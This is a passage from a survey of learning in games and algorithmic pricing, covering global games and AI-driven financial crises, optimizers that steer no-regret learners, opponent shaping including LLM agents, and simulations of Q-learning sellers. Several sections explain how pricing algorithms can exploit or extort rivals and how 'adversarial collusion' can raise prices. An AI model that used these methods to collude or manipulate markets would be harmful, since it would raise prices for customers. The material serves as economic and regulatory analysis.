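*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2019) gives a simple way to predict in which games learning will fail to settle. If two players take turns choosing the best reply to each other's last move, they end up either at a fixed point or in a loop. About 85% of random games have no loops when each player has two moves and the payoffs are unrelated, but only 2.7% have none when each player has ten moves and the payoffs conflict strongly. The prevalence of loops predicted quite well how often each of six learning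 rules, including level-k learning, failed to settle. There are exceptions among simple games, since *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that learning can be chaotic with just two moves per player.

The order of moves also affects whether play settles. According to *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (2021), players who take turns in a fixed order almost never reach an equilibrium in large random games. If the order is random, they almost always do, as long as the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

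These results give little reason to expect chaos among sellers of ordinary goods who respond to each other's current prices. Pangallo and colleagues point out that loops cannot occur in *supermodular* games, in which a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the other, and the two-seller market is such a game. Random games also lack the smoothness of real markets, where charging 5.01 instead of 5 makes little difference to profit. The results are more relevant when a seller's best reply can change direction, for example when a low-priced rival has sold out and charging more is more profitable. Galla and Farmer give financial markets, with their thousands of assets and possible strategies, as an example of a complicated game.

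### Knowing that the other knows

The players discussed so far either knew the payoffs or could learn them by playing repeatedly. In a financial panic, people must decide quickly while unsure how bad conditions are and what others know about them.

Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that a large but finite number of these levels can be a very poor substitute. The following example is a variation on his game.

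Two investors, Ann and Bob, can each invest in a project or stay out. Staying out pays 0. In good times the project pays each of them 1 if both invest, but an investor who goes in alone loses 2. In bad times anyone who invests loses 2. Good and bad times are equally likely, and only Ann learns which it is. If times are good, her computer automatically emails Bob. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ann and Bob then each see how many emails their own computer has sent.

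If Bob's computer has sent nothing, times are almost certainly bad, so he stays out. If Ann's computer has sent one email and received no reply, either her email or Bob's reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely (1% against 0.99%), because Bob's computer replies only if her email arrives. Ann therefore thinks Bob has probably heard nothing and is staying out, so she stays out too. The same reasoning applies to Bob if his computer has sent one email, to Ann if hers has sent two, and so on, so neither ever invests, even after fifty emails. If the good times were common knowledge, they could both invest and earn 1 each.

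*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result survives more realistic message timing and more than two players, but the result requires an implausible amount of reasoning. People who take only one or two steps of reasoning would presumably invest after a dozen emails and be better off for it.

### From two outcomes to one threshold

A little uncertainty can also determine which of two possible outcomes occurs. Suppose two investors hold shares in a fund. Leaving pays 0. Staying pays θ if the other investor stays and θ − 1 if the other leaves, where θ measures the strength of the fund. In *Macroeconomic Applications of Global Games*, Roldan credits Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme with introducing this type of game in 1993.

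If both investors know θ exactly, both stay when it is above 1 and both leave when it is below 0. In between there are two equilibria. At θ = 0.4, an investor who expects the other to stay earns 0.4 by staying, while one who expects the other to leave would lose 0.6 by staying. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the theory doesn't determine which one will prevail.

In a *global game*, each investor instead sees θ with a small private error. Suppose both stay if their own estimate is above a threshold k and leave if it is below. An investor whose estimate is exactly k thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other leaves with probability 1/2. Staying is then worth k − 1/2 on average. At the threshold an investor must be indifferent between staying and leaving, so k = 1/2.

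The investors could not follow any other pattern, though this is less obvious. Suppose the errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. An investor with an estimate below 0 leaves whatever the other does. For an investor with an estimate of 0.05, there is a 12.5% chance that the other's estimate is below 0. Staying is therefore worth at most 0.05 − 0.125, which is negative, so this investor leaves too. The same argument applies to every estimate up to 0.064. But if nobody stays below 0.064, staying also has a negative expected value below 0.116, and each repetition of the argument raises the boundary further. The reverse argument starts from investors with estimates above 1, who always stay, and lowers a second boundary until the two meet at 1/2.

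At θ = 0.4, both investors know they would gain if both stayed. They leave anyway, because each worries about what the other believes, including what the other believes about them. The threshold would still be 1/2 if the errors were a hundred times smaller, as long as they were not zero.

In this example, getting within 0.01 of the threshold takes about forty steps of reasoning, far more than people managed in the guessing game. But investors might also learn a threshold from experience. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, cites laboratory experiments in which people used thresholds, though not the ones theory predicts.

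### How public news can bring back two outcomes

The argument for a single threshold requires that an investor at the threshold has no idea whether the other is more or less optimistic. A public report can break this condition. Suppose a central bank publishes an estimate of 0.5 for θ. Both investors see it, and each knows the other has seen it. If the report and the private estimates all have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, they are equally reliable, so each investor averages the report with their own estimate.

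An investor whose combined estimate is 0.3 must have had private information worse than the report. She expects the other investor's combined estimate to be around 0.4, closer to 0.5 than her own. If she believes that he leaves only when his estimate is close to 0, she is confident that he will stay, and she stays too. If she believes that he leaves unless his estimate is close to 1, she is just as confident that he will leave, and she leaves too. A threshold near 0 and a threshold near 1 are therefore both equilibria again. If the report's standard deviation were 0.2, only one equilibrium threshold would remain.

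Market prices are also public reports. As traders' private information improves, prices may reveal more of it to everyone. More precise private information favours a single threshold on its own, but through its effect on prices it can make several outcomes possible again.

People may be better at avoiding this problem than the theory implies. Yang describes an experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels in which participants with public information consistently settled on a single threshold.

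### Shared data and speed in a crisis

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a global game to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. They build on work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who applied such games to currency attacks. In the paper's model, many traders decide simultaneously whether to run or stay. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ. Running pays 0, while staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis.

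A trader at the threshold considers every share of runners from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ. This trader is indifferent when b × θ = c, which puts the threshold at θ* = c/b. If b is twice c, crises occur whenever resilience θ is below 0.5.

Danielsson and Uthemann first consider how AI could give traders more precise private information. This leaves the threshold at 0.5 but makes behaviour change more abruptly around it. If traders' errors range up to 0.1 in either direction, a quarter of them run needlessly at a resilience of 0.55, and three quarters run at 0.45. If the errors are ten times smaller, nobody runs at 0.55 and everybody runs at 0.45. Crises are no more likely than before, but a small fall in resilience is enough to take the market from no run to a full run.

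This fits awkwardly with their expectation that, because every crisis differs from those in the historical data, AI will be least reliable in a crisis. If so, traders' information would be least precise just when the model's result depends on it being most precise, and the transition would be more gradual.

Their second effect comes from shared data. Financial firms buy much of their data from the same few vendors and may adopt similar AI models, so more of what they know is effectively public. Several outcomes may then become possible, as with the central bank's report, and a small piece of misinformation could set off a run.

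But sharing data is different from receiving a public report, which works because each trader knows that the others have seen it and will respond to it. If two programs use the same data without taking this into account, they may sell at the same time, but there is still only one threshold. Similar systems may also form different expectations. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found that identically prompted language models disagreed about what other investors would do, and that giving them slightly different private signals made their behaviour more similar.

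For the effect of speed, Danielsson and Uthemann let a fraction μ of the traders be AI systems whose attempts to run always succeed. Humans succeed only with probability p, and otherwise end up with the same payoff as if they had stayed. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ].

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the resilience a system needs to survive is 0.3 in a market with only human traders, 0.4 if half the traders are AI systems, and 0.5 if all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive in the human-only market but not in the mixed one.

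The formula is correct, but it has little to do with speed. The threshold rises because more withdrawals succeed, and it would rise just as much if the humans got better at withdrawing. In a real panic, slow traders often still sell, but later and at a worse price. Their selling adds to the crash, whereas in the model their failed attempts protect the system. Everyone in the model also decides at once, so nobody can gain by acting first. Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that crises could unfold in minutes instead of days may well be right, but it rests on episodes such as the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices, rather than on their equations.

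All three effects also depend on AI traders behaving as the equilibrium predicts. A Q-learning program has no beliefs about other traders and ends up with the threshold its past profits favour. In Yang's simulated currency attacks, this threshold often differed from the equilibrium one and sometimes led the programs to attack when they could expect to lose money.

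## Proofs and simulations of agents that exploit a rival's learning rule

A learning program usually changes its behaviour according to a fixed rule. A rival that knows the rule can work out how today's price will affect what the program charges next month. Computer scientists call the program the *learner* and the rival that plans around it the *optimizer*.

### What learning algorithms guarantee

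Suppose they play T rounds. In round t the optimizer chooses a_t and the learner chooses b_t, which earns the learner u(a_t, b_t). With sums over all T rounds, the learner's *regret* is

regret = max over b of Σ u(a_t, b) − Σ u(a_t, b_t).

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action. For example, if seller 1 always charges 6 and seller 2 always charges 4, seller 2 earns 40 per round. Its best fixed price, 4.5, would have earned 40.5, so its regret is 0.5 per round. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the optimizer does.

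The calculation holds seller 1's prices fixed, even though seller 1 might have reacted to a price of 4.5. A learner can therefore have no regret and still miss a much better long-run plan.

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure:

swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)].

Here π is any rule for replacing actions, such as "charge 4.5 wherever I charged 4, and 5 wherever I charged 6". For a no-swap-regret learner, the average swap regret per round also shrinks to zero.

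Many standard no-regret algorithms are also *mean-based*, which means that they nearly always play an action with one of the best records so far. Let σ_b be the total that action b would have earned up to now. A learner is mean-based if it plays b with probability at most γ whenever

σ_b < σ_b′ − γT

for some other action b′, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Q-learning comes with none of these guarantees, so the proofs that follow do not cover it.

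### Steering a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the optimizer's earnings with its *Stackelberg payoff*, the most it could earn in a single round if it announced its choice, or the probability of each choice, and the learner then gave its best reply. In the two-seller market, this payoff is the price leader's profit of 32.1.

Under mild assumptions, an optimizer that knows the game can get arbitrarily close to this payoff against any no-regret learner simply by repeating the leader's choice, because a learner that kept failing to play its best reply would build up regret. So a seller whose rival is a no-regret learner can charge 4.29 in every round and wait for the rival's price to reach 4.07.

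The optimizer can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the optimizer picks the row and the learner picks the column. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each cell, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg payoff is 0. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, whether the learner plays Left or Right.

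Suppose ε is 0.01 and the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. The learner always picks the column with the best record.

During the first 500 rounds that column is Left, and the optimizer earns nothing. By then, the columns' records are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round and falls behind Right after about five rounds. Middle is now the best reply and gains 1 per round, but takes 500 rounds to make up its deficit. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each, for a total of 990, or almost 1 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

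The learner earns 0 in total, and playing any one column in every round would not have earned it more, so it has no regret. But if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have earned 495 more. A no-swap-regret learner cannot keep making such mistakes, and Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against such a learner in the long run. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

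The same trick works in the two-seller market, but it raises seller 1's earnings by only 0.2%. A mean-based seller 2 gives its best reply to the average of seller 1's past prices. Seller 1 earns 32.14 per round if it always charges 4.29, and 32.21 if it charges 4.49 for the first half of the game and 4.10 for the second. The second plan earns more because seller 2's later prices still reflect seller 1's high early prices.

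The idea comes from auctions. In *Selling to a no-regret buyer* (2018), Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao, Jon Schneider and Matt Weinberg studied a seller who repeatedly auctions an item to a buyer who bids using a learning algorithm. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, the seller can always earn at least as much as from the best one-off auction, and more if the algorithm is mean-based. Other no-regret algorithms protect the buyer from this.

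A seller can also gain by giving up its own learning algorithm. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) considers two players who both use no-swap-regret algorithms. In almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one of them would do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. The two-seller market has a pure-strategy equilibrium, but a seller would still gain slightly by becoming the price leader.

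### Finding the right plan

The optimizer in these proofs knows the learner's payoffs, but a real seller may not know its rival's costs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has no strategy that secures the Stackelberg payoff against every no-regret learner, even if it has narrowed those payoffs down to two possibilities. Some no-regret learners behave in ways that keep the optimizer from finding out which possibility is true.

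The optimizer can solve the problem if it knows something about how the learner updates. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the optimizer knows the learner's type of algorithm and step sizes. It uses a small share of the rounds to estimate the learner's payoffs, then commits to a strategy that leaves some margin for error.

Mean-based learners are easier to exploit than no-swap-regret learners, but finding the right strategy against them can take much longer. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based, but much more slowly if it is a no-swap-regret learner.

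Even an optimizer that knows everything may be unable to compute the best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves this for a broad class of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that comes within a small fixed loss per round of the best one. Letting the optimizer randomise doesn't help. Zero-sum games are an exception, since the optimizer does almost as well as possible by playing its best reply to the learner's current strategy in each round.

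These results offer customers and rivals little protection in simple markets, because they apply to the hardest games and to near-perfect plans. A seller that holds its price at 4.29 needs hardly any computation.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues apply this theory to a market in which steering has a much larger effect. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce. Customers buy from the cheaper seller as long as its price is no more than 1. The price that maximizes joint profit is therefore 1, while the competitive price is close to zero.

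Seller 1 uses a no-regret learner. Seller 2 draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, whatever seller 1 does, so it cannot punish seller 1 for undercutting.

A version in which sellers can charge any price between 0 and 1 shows why prices rise anyway. Suppose seller 2 charges 1 with a probability of 37% and otherwise picks a price between 0.37 and 1, so that its price exceeds any p in that range with a probability of 0.37/p. If seller 1 charges 0.5, it sells 74% of the time and earns 0.37 on average. If it charges 0.9, it sells 41% of the time and again earns 0.37. Seller 1 gains nothing by cutting its price, because the extra sales only make up for the lower margin.

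By slightly adjusting the probabilities, seller 2 can make a price just below 1 the most profitable for seller 1. Seller 1 then sells only when seller 2 charges 1, and earns 0.37. Seller 2 sells the other 63% of the time at an average price of 0.58, and also earns 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average (exactly 2/e), compared with almost nothing under competition.

Seller 2 could earn more for a while by charging slightly less than seller 1 in every round, but seller 1's algorithm would learn to charge less. If seller 1 is a no-swap-regret learner, seller 2 cannot earn more in the long run than it does with its random prices. Seller 1 has no better reply to those prices than the one its algorithm learns, so the two algorithms form a Nash equilibrium. This contradicts the common view among economists that, without threats, prices stay high only if a seller is failing to maximise profit.

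The 0.74 figure comes from computing the equilibrium for up to 200 price levels. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a far weaker result for every no-regret learner: seller 2 can secure about 1% of the monopoly profit by picking prices uniformly at random. This bound is very cautious, since seller 1's best reply to uniformly random prices is a price of 0.5, which gives seller 1 a profit of 0.25 and seller 2 a profit of 0.125. Customers then pay 0.375 on average.

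The size of the effect depends heavily on the market. In the paper's second model, the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, but total demand is still fixed, so high prices never make customers stop buying. In the two-seller market, where the goods differ and some customers do stop buying, random prices would not help seller 2. Against a no-swap-regret learner, it could do no better than charge a steady price of 4.29, which produces a profit gain of only about 0.16.

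High prices also require that only one seller learn this way. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, in the market with identical goods, prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms.

### Is this collusion?

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that this outcome isn't collusion, because collusion requires at least two complicit parties. Seller 1 merely learns the best reply to the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should at least do. If that counted as collusion, seller 1 would have no reasonable way to avoid colluding. Only seller 2 behaves non-competitively, because it bases its prices on the whole repeated game instead of the current round.

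He seems right about the word, since tacit collusion would require seller 2 to respond to its rival, and it doesn't. But seller 1's innocence is less certain than he suggests. A firm that expects a sophisticated rival might install a no-regret learner because it makes high prices attractive to that rival, and its behaviour would look the same as that of a firm that had never considered this effect.

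Hartline's standard for competitive behaviour is also very strict, because he says regulators need to curtail optimizing over the repeated game. That would include a price leader that charges 4.29 because it expects its rival to follow, and such pricing is hard to condemn. Seller 2's random discounts might also look like ordinary sales promotions. Hartline accepts that regulators may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from one that prices badly, and concludes that they would have to regulate both.

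### Learning to shape a rival

The optimizers discussed so far need a plan before the game starts. *Opponent shaping* instead builds foresight into the learning algorithm. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA.

Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that determine each agent's strategy, and V¹ and V² their long-run payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ in whichever direction raises V¹, as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise the payoff it will get *after* its rival has taken one learning step. It changes θ¹ by approximately

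δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

The term δ ∇₁V¹ is the ordinary learning step, with step size δ. In the added part, ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's strategy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how agent 1's strategy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product is the value to agent 1 of influencing agent 2's learning. The factor η is the size of the step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take.

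The formula becomes simple for the two sellers if each one's strategy is just a price. The ordinary step is proportional to 12 − 4p₁ + p₂. When seller 2 raises its price by 1, seller 1 gets one more customer, who pays p₁, so ∇₂V¹ is p₁. The last factor, ∇₁∇₂V², is 1. Seller 1 therefore changes its price by

δ × (12 − 4p₁ + p₂ + ηp₁).

At the competitive price of 4, every term except ηp₁ cancels out, so seller 1 raises its price. It settles at 4.29, the price leader's price, when η is 0.25 and its rival is an ordinary learner. If both sellers use LOLA, they settle at 4.36 and earn 33.3 each, a profit gain of 0.33. Neither seller remembers past prices, so they can't be punishing each other.

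Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with agents that remember the previous round. Each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a success because the agents learn to cooperate out of self-interest. But tit-for-tat is a reward-punishment strategy, and if "cooperate" means charging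 a high price, the agents have learned tacit collusion.

Each agent also has a reason to adopt LOLA. Against an ordinary learner, switching to LOLA raises an agent's payoff from −1.99 to −1.28. The other agent can then raise its own payoff from −1.54 to −1.04 by switching too. A more elaborate version, which expects its rival to use LOLA, gains nothing from the extra foresight, since it gets −1.17 against a LOLA agent and standard LOLA gets −1.04.

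### Where LOLA fails

The results just described require exact knowledge of the rival's payoffs and strategy. Foerster and colleagues also tried LOLA in a game where two players collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. When the agents had access to their rival's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to infer those parameters from the rival's behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from players who take every coin they can.

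LOLA agents also treat every rival as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when the rival also uses LOLA. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call the resulting behaviour "arrogant". *COLA* (2022) explains that the agents are arrogant because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

Two agents that each try to exploit the other's learning can both lose heavily, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and if only one swerves, the driver who goes straight wins 1 from the other. If both go straight, each loses 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that a LOLA agent usually goes straight to teach its rival to swerve. This earned 0.94 per round against an ordinary learner, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

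Later methods try to fix this. *LOQA* (2024) describes one that mixes LOLA with a more stable learning rule and another that drops the assumption that the rival is an ordinary learner.

### Shaping over many steps

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, treats each episode of the game as a single move in a larger game. The agent chooses a strategy for the episode, the rival learns from the result, and this repeats 100 times. M-FOS learns by trial and error, over many such sequences, to choose strategies that maximise its total payoff. It needs no formula for how the rival learns, and it can accept early losses if they lead to larger gains many steps later.

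In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which never yields less than −2. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until its rival cooperates, then switches between defecting and a strategy that rewards cooperation just enough to keep the rival cooperating. Because ordinary learners adjust in small steps, they never catch up with these switches.

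M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other and averaged −1.01. They had first trained against ordinary learners, which were gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents.

M-FOS can also exploit a rival that does not learn in small steps. Lu and colleagues tested it against one that sees M-FOS's next strategy in advance and computes a best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 and called *extortion*. An extortion strategy ties the two players' payoffs together so that the rival does best by cooperating, even though the extortioner gains more from it. The fast, committed seller in Brown and MacKay's model gives its rival a similar incentive.

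M-FOS would be difficult to use in a real market. In training, it repeatedly restarts its rival's learning from scratch, and in these small games it is given the rival's exact strategy after every step. A seller has only one history with each competitor and sees only the competitor's prices. The seller could train M-FOS against a simulated competitor, but the result would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

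### Shaping language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, played repeated games by producing a single letter per round. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so that it could learn how its earlier moves had changed its rival. The shaper's prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

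When both models were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and earned an average of 1 per round. A shaper could lead its rival into exploitable outcomes in this game, in Chicken, and in matching pennies, which is a zero-sum game. In games where the two models' interests were better aligned, shaping led them to coordinate and raised their combined payoff. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds and tested each trained pair in 100 games.

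The models could shape each other because they kept training on the results of their games. A firm that sets prices with an off-the-shelf language model usually doesn't retrain it after every few rounds, so a rival could influence the model's prompt but not its parameters. The experiment is more relevant to firms that regularly fine-tune a model on their own sales data.

### Exploiting a rival and sharing the gains

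A seller can also try to exploit a rival that has already finished learning. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) took three Q-learning programs from earlier pricing studies, including the one by Calvano and colleagues. They trained each program against a copy of itself, froze its pricing rule, and put it in a market with an "attacker" that initially knew nothing about the rule.

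The program's next price depends only on the two current prices, so the attacker can map what the program charges after each pair. The attacker tries prices at random, and when it runs out of new pairs nearby, it takes the shortest known route to one it hasn't visited. Once the map is complete, the attacker calculates which repeating sequence of prices earns it the most.

| Market | Program's profit when exploited | Attacker's profit when exploiting | Profit of each when sharing |
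|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper seller gets all customers | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Same, but customers buy less at high prices | 0 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Dearer seller keeps some customers | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

In the first two markets, the attacker takes every sale from the program. But the program's owner would soon notice and retrain it or switch it off. Rocher and colleagues found that retraining restored the program's profit, and that repeated rounds of attack and retraining slowly lowered profits overall.

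The attacker can avoid this by choosing a sequence that lets both sellers earn more than at the original equilibrium, as in the last column. Rocher and colleagues call this *adversarial collusion*. The program's owner then has little reason to intervene.

The attacker's stated new goal is to maximise the average of the two profits, but the reported figures don't quite fit this. In the second market, the exploitative sequence averages 0.12 and the shared one 0.09, and the third market shows the same pattern. So the search must also have favoured an equal split. Sharing costs the attacker between 30% and 63% of its profit, so it makes sense only if the rival's owner would otherwise respond fairly soon.

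The attack is much faster than Q-learning. The attacker needed between 420 and 1,451 price changes to be sure of finding the best sequence, which takes at most about two months at one change per hour. The method also worked with three sellers, though the map then has 25 times as many price combinations.

In the model, the sellers face symmetric demand and the attacker's only advantage is its algorithm. A small seller could therefore carry out adversarial collusion too, although the University of Oxford (2023), in its announcement of the study, describes it as something a dominant firm does to sellers with weaker algorithms. The mechanism resembles what the FTC alleges about Amazon's Project Nessie.

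This wouldn't be collusion either by Hartline's reasoning, since only the attacker sets out to raise prices. Rocher and colleagues warn that it might fall outside EU and US competition law.

Like the sellers in Lamba and Zhuk's model, the attacker can decode its rival's program only if the program doesn't change in the meantime.

In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) extend adversarial collusion to a more general case. They first show that simulations of Q-learning sellers usually give every seller the same settings, such as how quickly it stops exploring. When the settings differ, sellers have difficulty reaching an outcome in which they all earn supracompetitive profits. Grondin and colleagues then show that high prices become possible again, without identical settings, when agents model their rivals directly and pursue two objectives at once.

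## Simulations of reinforcement-learning sellers

Most simulated sellers use *reinforcement learning*, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. Q-learning is one of its simplest forms. Unlike Rocher and colleagues' attacker, these sellers are not designed to find a rival's weaknesses.

### Two programs and fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning programs in a market where each customer buys from seller 1, from seller 2 or not at all. With their baseline numbers, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

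q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

Economists call this *logit demand* and often use it to model real industries. Each unit costs 1 to produce. At the competitive price of about 1.47, each seller serves 47% of customers and earns 0.223. At the price that maximizes joint profit, about 1.93, each serves 36% and earns 0.338, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

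The programs choose among 15 equally spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the joint-profit price. Each program's rule depends only on the last round's prices, so it covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations. In round t, each program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt). In the setting that Calvano and colleagues study most closely, β is 0.000004, so the programs still choose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million. A run ends once neither program's rule has changed for 100,000 rounds. Runs last from about 400,000 to several million rounds.

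Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 such contests for each of 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate. The average profit gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination, and 0.85 in the setting just described. In that setting, the two programs ended up charging the same steady price in 28% of runs. In another 37% their prices were steady but different, and in the rest prices cycled, usually between two pairs of prices.

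The gain was smaller in other markets but did not disappear. It was 0.64 with three sellers, 0.56 with four, and 0.7 when two sellers could choose among 100 prices. It fell below 0.6 when an additional seller entered and left the market at random.

Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original code into another programming language and again found gains of 0.7 to 0.9 and price wars after a seller undercuts. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain the original results, but rerunning the same market provides little evidence about how programs would behave in a different one.

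### Forcing a seller to undercut

Calvano and colleagues used the one-round price-cut test described earlier to find out what kept prices high. In runs where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to around 1.54, however large the forced cut was. Prices usually returned to normal after five to seven rounds. Undercutting lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

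The punishment is milder than the textbook strategy of charging the competitive price forever, which Calvano and colleagues never observed. They suggest, plausibly, that programs experimenting this much would soon start a permanent price war by accident, so only forgiving strategies can survive the learning phase.

After a small forced price cut, both programs, including the one that had just undercut, went even lower in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot. But they also report that their programs cut prices after any departure from the usual ones, which fits Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding that programs "punish" price rises too. The shape of the price path is therefore weaker evidence than the fact that undercutting lost money.

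### Sellers that take turns

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. The programs learned collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in asymmetric cycles, but average prices were still above the competitive level. Maskin and Tirole's theory allows both outcomes.

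Averages can hide this difference. In *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, Siegieda (2026) grouped runs of Klein's market by price pattern. Some runs settled at the joint-profit price, some settled at other steady prices, and the rest cycled widely around a similar average.

### High prices by mistake

Programs may also charge high prices because they have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than programs that had a memory and valued future profits. The threat of punishment can't deter programs of the first kind, so they must have failed to learn a more profitable strategy.

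Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) report in *Artificial Collusion* that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggest too little exploration is one cause of high prices. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting is profitable, as in Chica and colleagues' proof.

Programs can also overestimate the profit from a high price when they experiment in step. Suppose the two sellers from the running example can charge only 4 or 6, and each program tracks its average profit at each price. If both choose at random and independently, a price of 4 earns 40 or 32, which averages 36, and a price of 6 earns 36 or 24, which averages 30, so both programs learn to charge 4. But if they always happen to choose the same price, 4 earns 32 and 6 earns 36, so both learn to charge 6. In this market, 6 earns more on average whenever the programs' choices match more than 80% of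 the time.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, explain how the sellers' choices become linked in Hansen, Misra and Pai's *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021). Both sellers run the same algorithm, which involves no randomness. After two rounds the two copies are in the same internal state, so they make the same choice in every round from the third on. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza found a looser link between programs that explore at random. If the programs learn slowly enough, their estimates can become linked and sustain high prices, although other learning rates can break the link.

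In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) study how randomness affects programs that choose between a high and a low price without knowing that a rival exists. Two identical programs that never randomise always end up at the high price, while programs that keep randomising forever never stay there in the long run. If the randomness gradually fades, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, either outcome is possible.

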